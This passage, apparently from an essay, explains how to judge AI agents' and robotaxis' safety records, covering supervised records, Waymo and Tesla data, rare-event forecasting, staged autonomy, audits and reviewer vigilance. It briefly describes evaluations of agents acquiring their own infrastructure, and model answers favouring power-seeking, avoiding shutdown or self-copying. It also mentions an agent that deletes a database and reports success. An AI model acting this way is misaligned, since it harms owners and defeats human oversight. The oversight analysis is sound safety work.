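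The definition of a failure matters just as much. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested language models that turn written descriptions into SysML v2, a language engineers use to model systems. All 604 cases ended without an error, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But the models produced valid output on the first attempt in only 309 cases. Software checked each result against the language's rules and sent errors back for correction, so the 0.5% applies to the models together with that checker. Only output that breaks the rules counts as a failure, so output that follows them but describes the wrong machine would count as a success. The bound also combines results from four language models. If each had handled a quarter of the cases, the bound for any one of them would be about 2%.

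In tests of dangerous capabilities, a clean record means the AI never succeeded. An evaluator might divide a harmful task, such as an AI setting up its own computing infrastructure, into four steps and start the agent at each step ten times. If all 40 attempts fail, the evaluator wants to know how likely the agent is to complete the whole task given many attempts.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean record proves depends heavily on what happens when the agent fails a step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to complete all four steps in a row. The record then supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts, because the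 agent can pass each step on a separate lucky attempt. When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of finishing if the agent has to start over, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than when the evaluator started it at that step. The 40 failed attempts can't confirm this, because an agent that reached the third step by itself might have learned something on the way that the evaluator's prepared starting point left out.

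## Why a supervised record may not predict unsupervised performance

Applying the rule of three to a system's record means crediting the system alone for every task completed without a failure. If someone was supervising, that person deserves part of the credit, because the record shows how the system and its supervisor performed together.

Suppose an agent finishes 1,000 tasks without doing any harm, but its overseer stepped in during 30 of them. The owner reviews those 30 and judges that half would otherwise have ended in harm. Left alone, the agent would have caused harm in about 15 tasks, or 1.5%. An owner who looked only at the clean record would have put the upper bound on that rate at 0.3%. If the overseer leaves and the agent gets another 1,000 similar tasks, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finishing them all without causing harm.

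The 1.5% is a rough estimate. Even if the owner judged all 30 cases correctly, 15 failures in 1,000 tasks could come from a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.5%. The cases are also hard to judge, because once the overseer steps in, nobody can see how the task would have ended.

An agent and its overseer can produce a clean record without much luck. If the agent fails on a share p of tasks and the overseer stops a share d of those failures in time, the rate of harm per task is p(1 − d). If p is 1.5% and d is 95%, that rate is 0.075%, and the pair has a 47% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without harm.

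Overseers also influence which tasks enter the record. The Salt Lake City commuters used their cars' automation less in bad weather, heavy traffic and roadworks, so its record came mostly from easier stretches. Sometimes an overseer makes the system look worse than it is, as the driver in the Katy crash did by overriding Tesla's software.

Engineers can reduce the guesswork by simulating what the system would have done if nobody had stepped in. The robotaxi company Waymo published such an analysis in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the operators had not taken over. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

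### Disengagement counts

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test, either because the system detects a fault or because the test driver takes over for safety. Companies that test automated cars in California have reported their disengagements to the state for years. According to a California State Assembly paper, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, slightly over half of them with a driver.

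Miles driven per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank self-driving companies because it depends on much more than the software. One company may test in a crowded city centre and another on quiet suburban roads. A cautious driver also takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A count of disengagements doesn't show how many of them prevented a crash.

A fall in the number of interventions is also ambiguous, because the agent may be failing less or the overseer may be missing more. If an agent would fail on 15 of 1,000 tasks, an overseer who stops 95% of those failures will intervene about 14 times and miss about one failure. If the overseer grows careless and stops only 60%, they will intervene nine times and miss six. The number of useful interventions has fallen by more than a third, which can look like progress if no one has discovered the extra failures. When Anthropic's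 employees began to intervene less, the drop alone would not have shown that Claude had improved, but the company could also point to a rising success rate.

Judging companies by how often their test drivers take over from the automated system gives them a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the count and make the tests more dangerous.

### Waymo on streets and on freeways

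Records of driverless miles mostly avoid this difficulty, because nobody is at the wheel to prevent a crash. Waymo has published by far the largest such record, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, after adjusting for where in each city its cars drive.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
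| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate includes an adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but it can't account for the whole gap. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows the same reduction.

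Independent researchers have also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

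On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. A video from the next day showed another Waymo car trying to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

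Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It had begun offering passengers freeway trips in California only a year earlier, and Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas. A car that is much safer than human drivers at city junctions can still misread a closed lane at 65 miles an hour.

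These incidents would not have appeared in a crash record either, because none of them was a crash. The DMV acted because of how often cars drove into places where people were working, before any car had hit someone.

Yue's trial on a toy inbox similarly left out the condition that caused the failure in her real one. More miles on city streets would have reduced the uncertainty about city streets but not about freeways. To find such gaps, an owner can list the conditions an agent will meet without supervision and count how often each has come up in the record. If a condition has never come up, the record doesn't show how the agent will handle it, even if the total is in the hundreds of millions.

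### Changed software

Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May and, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), updated its software to handle emergency closures and construction better. The cars began returning to freeways in late July. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the DMV found the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes.

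Waymo then recalled 4,488 robotaxis. In late November, Hale (2026) wrote in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company had counted 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and had no final fix. It was still testing on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel. In effect, it had restored supervision in the conditions where its record had proved weak.

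Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's mileage is harder to interpret because its software and vehicles constantly change. Many of the 271.3 million miles come from versions no longer in use. Waymo replies that it has driven far more in recent years, so most of the total is recent, and that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology. Splitting the miles by version would also leave too few in each group for a firm conclusion.

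Miles pooled across software versions can show how Waymo's service has affected road safety overall, but not whether the next version is safe. Waymo doesn't use them for that. It assesses each new version before release using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The vendor of an AI agent may replace the underlying model without the owner doing anything. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure, spread evenly over six versions. If the versions behave alike, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the owner can count only the current version's 500 tasks, the bound is about 0.6%. The appropriate bound usually lies between the two, depending on how much the latest update changed.

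### Failures that cluster

The three cars on Route 101 entered the same closure on the same day. They presumably shared whatever weakness led them into it, so counting them as three independent failures would overstate the evidence. Successes may not be independent either. If an agent edits 20 files in one session with the same model and instructions, the twentieth clean edit adds less evidence than the first.

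Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of actions in the same session. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if all the actions in a session succeed or fail together. With m actions per session, each action varies together with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A record of n actions is then as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

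n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 actions in 50 sessions, m is 20. The table shows what happens to the upper bound if none of the actions fails.

| Correlation within a session (ρ) | Equivalent independent actions | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

A correlation of 0.3 would fit an agent that works perfectly in most sessions but fails on about 30% of its actions in an occasional bad one, perhaps because it misunderstands the project at the start and builds on the mistake. Fifty clean sessions can't rule out that 6% of sessions are bad. In that case the agent would fail on 1.8% of its actions overall (30% of 6%), close to the 2.0% in the table. If failures cluster in some other pattern with the same correlation, a clean record may be stronger evidence than the formula implies, so 149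 is best treated as a cautious figure.

An owner can't estimate ρ, the correlation between outcomes in the same session, from a record without failures, because every outcome is the same. But if the agent's minor errors, such as typos and wrong file names, tend to occur in the same few sessions, its serious failures may too. The owner can also spread the trial over more, shorter sessions. Even with a ρ of 0.3, the same 1,000 actions in 500 sessions of two would count as about 769 independent actions.

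Failures also cluster across sessions. Thousands of people may use the same model in the same week, and one unusual kind of input could make it fail for all of them. Their combined record can contain a very large number of successes without including a single example of that input.

### How Waymo and Tesla removed the human from the car

Waymo and Tesla have both taken human monitors out of their robotaxis, but at different speeds and with different public evidence. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles.

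Tesla began supervised robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars. Musk announced the removal of in-car monitors in Austin around January 2026, but the change took longer to reach the whole fleet. According to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), data from an independent tracking site suggested that the whole Austin service had become driverless seven months after the announcement.

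In July 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Suppose that "notable" includes every crash with an injury. Waymo's figure for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so cars exactly as safe as those drivers would still have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The 95% upper bound on the injury crash rate from Tesla's record is about 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the human rate. It would take about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as people by this measure.

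Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That is enough distance for the comparison, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of crashes over those miles. In early December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not tell whether this included miles with a human monitor. If it did, the total reflects the performance of Tesla's employees as well as its software.

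Waymo's published evidence is much easier to check than Tesla's. It gives driverless miles for each city and identifies the crash reports it counted, so outsiders can redo the analysis. IIHS found that Waymo was the only company to provide its driverless mileage voluntarily. Federal rules make companies report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether those miles had a human driver. Outsiders therefore have less basis for judging Tesla's cars than Waymo's, but this does not show that Tesla's cars are less safe.

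Even Waymo's driverless record depends partly on human help. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a remote employee a request for information. Reimer told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes." If Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring more remote staff, it would be reducing supervision again, and the old record would come from a service with more remote staff per car.

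Regulators may require surprisingly few miles of supervised driving before a company can remove the safety driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then at least 50,000 miles without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. A car with ten times the average human rate of injury crashes in Waymo's cities would have about a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The mileage requirement can catch very bad cars, but the rest of the assurance has to come from the safety case that the rules also require.

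### What an average score leaves out

Owners of AI agents sometimes use a capability score instead of a long record. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known scores, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A rising time horizon is good evidence that models are becoming more capable. But it doesn't directly measure which tasks an agent completes almost every time, which an owner needs to know before they stop checking its work.

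Suppose a model has a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning that it succeeds at half of tasks that long, and is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional 24 hours of work, and the tasks it can complete more reliably are much shorter.

| Chance of success | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours 39 minutes |
| 99% | 21 minutes |
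| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

Real agents don't follow this curve exactly. Some recover from their mistakes, and some tasks depend more on one hard step than on length. The table mainly shows how large the gap can be between an agent that usually works and one that almost never fails. Progress may not close that gap for a particular owner. If the time horizon doubles and the owner starts handing over jobs twice as long, the chance of failure per job stays the same in this model.

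The time-horizon score also treats all failures alike. One agent may get stuck and report it, while another with the same score deletes the wrong database and reports success. The second needs far more supervision, but only a record of how each agent fails would show the difference.

### Stress tests

Serious failures are so rare that waiting for them can take too long. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to support a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. Waymo has driven nearly that far and says it still has too few miles for one. Other kinds of evidence are available sooner, but each depends on an assumption that the evidence can't confirm.

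A stress test gives a system the cases most likely to make it fail. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 meets a freeway closure. Three thousand ordinary trips would probably include none. If engineers stage 300 varied closures and the car handles all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate at closures is 1%. Since closures are rare, they would then cause a failure on at most about one trip in a million. It would take about 3 million ordinary trips without a failure to support the same claim.

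Waymo reports that its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

These results from the company's own simulations are encouraging, but the cases came from situations in which people had failed. Software can fail where people find driving easy. Most drivers easily recognise a closed lane, so a collection of human crashes may contain few examples of the mistake that took Waymo off the freeways.

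Stress tests don't work when nobody thinks of the right case, or when the staged version is easier than the real one. They also require a sound estimate of how often the hard case occurs. If closures occur on one trip in 100, the bound in the example rises a hundredfold. A high failure rate in a stress test is little guide to ordinary use until someone weights it by how common such cases are.

Researchers can use a computer to search for inputs that make a language model behave badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the search may find inputs so strange that no user would write them, or it may cover the wrong inputs and miss the ones that users will write.

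### Counting precursors

A precursor is a less serious event that sometimes leads to a serious one. If an agent tries to delete a file outside its assigned folder once in 200 tasks, and one such attempt in 50 would destroy something important, the estimated rate of serious loss is one in 10,000 tasks. The agent's owner can measure the rate of attempts within a few thousand tasks, long before a loss is likely.

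California's new rules will require self-driving car companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, along with collisions and miles driven. Unlike a disengagement, hard braking doesn't depend on how nervous a test driver is, and it can happen in an empty car.

The weak point in predicting harm from its precursors is the estimate of how often a precursor leads to harm. Even if none of Waymo's 11 entries into closed lanes led to a collision, and even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24%. The rate can also differ between systems. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 crashes with any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes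 for Waymo, but it would underestimate them for a system that makes few small mistakes but some terrible ones.

People can also make a precursor less useful as a warning by trying to reduce it directly. A company that wants less hard braking could make its cars brake later, and an owner could instruct an agent not to report minor errors. People can also misread a precursor. NASA's engineers had an excellent one in the eroded O-rings, but officials treated the rings' survival as evidence of a safety margin.

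### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate how a language model will behave across many more requests than a developer can test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one if it is repeated. A single safe answer can't show whether the chance of a dangerous one is one in ten or one in a million.

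The researchers therefore estimated that chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each test request. In some experiments they sampled many answers to the same request and counted the bad ones. In most, they used the probabilities the model assigns to words to calculate how likely it was to produce a particular harmful text. They then examined how the highest elicitation probabilities grew with the size of the test.

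Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these thresholds have exponents of −4 and −3, so the second exponent is three quarters the size of the first. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have an exponent of −2.25, which is a probability of 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a probability of about 2%. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values instead of using two points. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

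The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Across all test sizes, however, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

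Another experiment is closer to the problem of supervising agents. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned it different jobs and personalities, then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the error was 14 points. Those are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast, because the test results look safe.

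The method can also show how small risks add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

Each forecast is based on the ten riskiest requests, so an unrepresentative sample can make it inaccurate, and a small test may include no requests from the most dangerous part of the range. The experiments also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while popular models handle billions of requests. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does during a long task with real tools, and running such a task hundreds of times costs much more than sampling a short reply.

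Jones and colleagues also assumed that the mix of requests would be the same after release as in the test. They note that attackers adapt and users take models into new settings. An owner who stops supervising an agent is likely to change the mix too, by giving the agent longer jobs, wider access and tasks that used to seem too risky.

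## Handing over autonomy in steps

An owner can hand over one kind of action at a time, and write down the conditions for each step before the agent starts building a track record.

### A plan for an inbox

Suppose someone wants an agent to manage their email. For each kind of action, they first identify the failure that matters and estimate its cost, considering whether they could undo it. They then set the tolerable failure rate at the point where checking costs as much as it saves. If a check takes 20 cents' worth of their time and they would notice every error, the earlier cost-of-checking rule gives these figures.

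| Action | Failure that matters | Loss from one failure | Tolerable rate | Clean actions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label a message | Wrong label | $2 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Archive a message | Something important goes unread | $20 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Send a reply | Wrong or embarrassing reply | $200 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Delete permanently | A needed message is gone | $20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

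If the agent takes 50 actions of each kind a day, the owner can stop approving labels on the first day, archiving after six days and replies after two months. Permanent deletion would take more than 16 years, so it makes more sense to change the action. If the agent can only move mail to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, and the owner checks the folder now and then, a mistaken deletion does about as much harm as mistaken archiving, and 300 actions without a mistake are enough. The losses are guesses, but even rough ones are enough to separate labelling from permanent deletion.

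Software outside the agent has to enforce the plan. Yue's approval rule failed because it existed only in the agent's context. The plan also needs limits on quantity, because correctly archiving 300 messages one at a time is weak evidence that the agent can correctly archive 5,000 at once.

### One class of action at a time

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents don't need approval to read files or to edit those in the user's own workflow and data directories, but they need it to write anywhere else or to submit a job. The developers want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before they let it do so unattended.

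Evidence about one class of action may not apply to another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes formal rules for widening an agent's authority, does not count skill at analysis as evidence that an agent can act on its analysis. An agent that picks good stocks, for example, hasn't shown that it can place orders safely. Under the proposed rules, results from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, are evidence about that environment only. The rules also allow for minimum observation periods and limits on value that rise in stages.

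The most detailed promotion rule is in *The Digital Apprentice*, a proposal by Weber and Taneja (2026), whose company makes the approval tool described earlier. For each skill, the agent first only observes. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally it acts alone. Once the agent has started drafting, each promotion requires a recorded human decision and a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods before.

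Taken literally, the requirement for improvement would block an agent that needed no corrections in either period. Their trial also doesn't show whether the rule identifies safe agents, because they measured only the quality of the agent's writing, as scored by another AI model.

Most people don't seem to grant autonomy this way. How freely an agent works seems to depend much more on who is using it than on what it is doing. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy agents had, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit.

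### Why the run has to be fixed beforehand

Suppose an owner wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 and plans a test of 299 tasks with no failures allowed. An agent with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing. If the agent fails once, the owner may extend the test to 473 tasks, which would have been enough if the plan had allowed one failure. After a second failure, they may extend it again to 628.

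An owner who chose any one of these tests in advance would wrongly pass the agent 5% of the time. An owner who moves from one test to the next will wrongly pass the agent 9.3% of the time. An owner who restarts the count after every failure and waits for 299 clean tasks in a row is certain to pass the agent eventually, after about 1,900 tasks on average. Any agent's record has good and bad stretches, and an owner who can stop at any time can stop at the end of a good one.

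An owner who doesn't want to fix the number of tasks can fix the stopping rule instead. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each task, the owner compares how well two possible failure rates explain the record so far. For rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100, the ratio after n clean tasks and k failures is

(0.999/0.99)^n × (0.001/0.01)^k.

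With a 5% chance of error each way, the owner stops the test and accepts the lower failure rate when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and accepts the higher rate when it falls to 1/19. Each clean task raises the ratio by about 0.9%, so an agent that never fails passes after 326 tasks. Each failure divides the ratio by ten, which takes about 255 more clean tasks to make up. An agent with one failure needs about 580 clean tasks to pass, and one with two failures needs about 835. Two failures within the first 185 tasks end the test in favour of the higher rate.

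An agent needs at least 326 tasks to pass, 27 more than in the fixed test, but it can still pass after a single failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 72% chance of passing at the first opportunity, and most such agents that miss it pass later.

Passing is evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but it doesn't prove the rate is one in 1,000. The test compares only those two rates, and the true rate may lie between them. An agent that fails once in 255 tasks has at least an even chance of passing. After 326 clean tasks, the owner can't rule out a rate of one in 110 with 95% confidence. To rule out one in 1,000, the owner could test it against one in 10,000, which takes about 3,270 clean tasks.

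Wald's limits assume the owner follows the stopping rule. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a slightly stricter version that lets the owner look after every task and stop for any reason. The owner passes the agent only if the ratio reaches 20, which takes 332 clean tasks. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the test goes on.

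The agent must stay the same throughout the test. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies a related method to testing language models, requires the tester to settle on the model before drawing the test cases. If a vendor replaces the model after 200 tasks, the owner should start a new test, or at least discount the old results.

### What restores supervision

The plan should also list what would make an action need approval again. The clearest reason is a failure of the kind the owner named at the start. Others are a new model, access to new tools, conditions the record doesn't cover, and a rise in the minor errors that tend to come before serious ones.

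*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. It would demote an agent automatically if, for example, a model upgrade made its error measures worse. Weber and Taneja also make demotion automatic, but they require a person to approve every promotion. Requiring approval only for promotion makes sense because a mistaken promotion can let serious failures through, which is worse than the checking time wasted by an unnecessary demotion.

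Automatic demotion works only if someone or something notices that the agent has got worse. One of Weber and Taneja's triggers is a rise in the rate of human corrections, but once an agent works alone, people review little of its output and so have few chances to correct it. Weber and Taneja recognise a similar problem at the promotion stage, where a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The owner therefore needs to keep some checks in place after the handover.

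### Random audits

One option is to check a random sample of finished tasks. If the owner checks 10% of them and spots 80% of the failures in that sample, each failure has an 8% chance of being caught. On average, 12.5 failures (1/0.08) will occur up to and including the first one caught, and there is a 5% chance that the owner catches none of the first 36.

For the email agent, 12.5 wrong labels cost $25, which hardly anyone would mind. The same number of bad replies costs $2,500, so the owner might want to check more than one in ten. The same number of wrong permanent deletions costs $250,000. Auditing one in ten suits failures that are cheap, reversible and unlikely to build on one another, but not actions where a single failure is unacceptable.

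Audits also add to the record, though slowly. An owner who audits at this rate and finds no failures can rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 after about 37,500 tasks, compared with 3,000 if they noticed every failure. The owner has to select tasks at random, because a reviewer who picks the shortest or most familiar ones will learn little about the rest. The owner can still check some classes more often than others, for example by checking every reply to a new address but only one label in twenty.

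### Measures that keep people checking

All of this depends on people continuing to check carefully after months with few failures. Researchers have proposed several ways to help them do so, but have tested few of these on people who supervise AI agents.

| Measure | Support so far |
| --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Tested in laboratory search tasks, and in routine use at airports |
| Rotation and fixed breaks | Proposed for AI agents, but evidence from breast screening counts against fixed breaks |
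| A second checker | Tested on image inspection and process monitoring, with mixed results |
| Overseers who gain nothing from approving | Proposed |
| Fewer approval requests | Supported by a simulation, but not by an experiment with people |
| Controls that allow small corrections | Supported by a survey of car owners |

#### Planted errors

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Airports try to counter this with threat-image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener it was a test. Many countries require it, and screeners who miss too many fakes have to take more training.

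Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one of their four experiments, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the real targets in ordinary blocks of trials and 75.6% in blocks with planted targets, without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, planted targets helped even when nobody told the students which ones they had missed. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common.

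The benefit did not extend to targets the researchers never planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got no better at finding Os. Bahner's students were similarly prepared for missed alarms but not for wrong diagnoses. If an owner plants only coding errors in an agent's work, a reviewer may get no better at noticing that the agent has read a file it shouldn't have.

The experiments also used far more planted targets than an owner could. In the one with 32 students, planted targets doubled the share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%. An owner whose agent rarely fails would have to fake two tasks in five to match that. Airports plant fewer, and Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that used the system than at those that didn't. But screeners' performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.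 Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) also note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some fakes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but did not test, planting known errors in the work of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Even if planted errors didn't make reviewers more alert, they would give the owner an estimate of d, the chance that the reviewer notices a failure. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. A cautious owner would use the lower end of that interval, and would make sure that no planted error could take effect if the reviewer missed it.

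#### Rotation, breaks and second checkers

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that employers enforce breaks, divide long periods of supervision among several people, and rotate staff between work with and without AI. Evidence that unused skills fade supports having staff work without AI, but the case for fixed breaks is weaker than it may seem.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not fall as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% by the 200th case, which meant fewer false alarms. The researchers recommend letting experts choose the length of their sessions.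 They also cite an airport study in which screeners who worked for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

These experts could take a break when they felt tired, so the results don't show that people can work indefinitely. A similar study in Norway found a small fall in cancer detection over the first 100 cases. Reading mammograms also keeps a person busier than waiting for an agent to do something wrong.

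A second checker can help, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. Two people who each independently catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%, but in practice each may relax because the other is there. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. The second inspector spent less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but when the marks were hidden, neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both versions.

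Two people monitoring automation at the same time may do no better than one. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals, and a chemical-plant simulation in which pairs together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person did. An owner who wants two reviews of an agent's work should probably have the second reviewer work separately, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

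Mitchell and colleagues also recommend an overseer who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. A manager with a deadline, for example, has a reason to approve a doubtful change. The precaution is sensible, but they don't test it.

#### Fewer and better approval requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a model in which having an agent ask about everything backfires. A program scores the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a chosen score to a human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C requests. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

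| Requests before fatigue (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions go ahead without review if there are too few requests, and a tired reviewer approves them if there are too many. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so the percentages are weak evidence about any actual agent. The model mainly shows that if reviewers tire in this way, each unnecessary request makes their review of the important ones less reliable.

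Yan's experiment shows that reducing approval requests can also go wrong. People who set standing rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond their tasks than people who decided on every action, and about 14 points fewer than an automated reviewer. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the standing rules. They had usually chosen "ask" as the rule, which postponed decisions instead of settling them. An owner who wants fewer prompts may do better to forbid some actions outright and allow harmless ones.

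Clearer approval prompts might also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each prompt show whether the user can undo the action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. Those developers may just be more careful, so the survey doesn't show that clearer prompts would change anyone's habits.

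#### Cooperative steering

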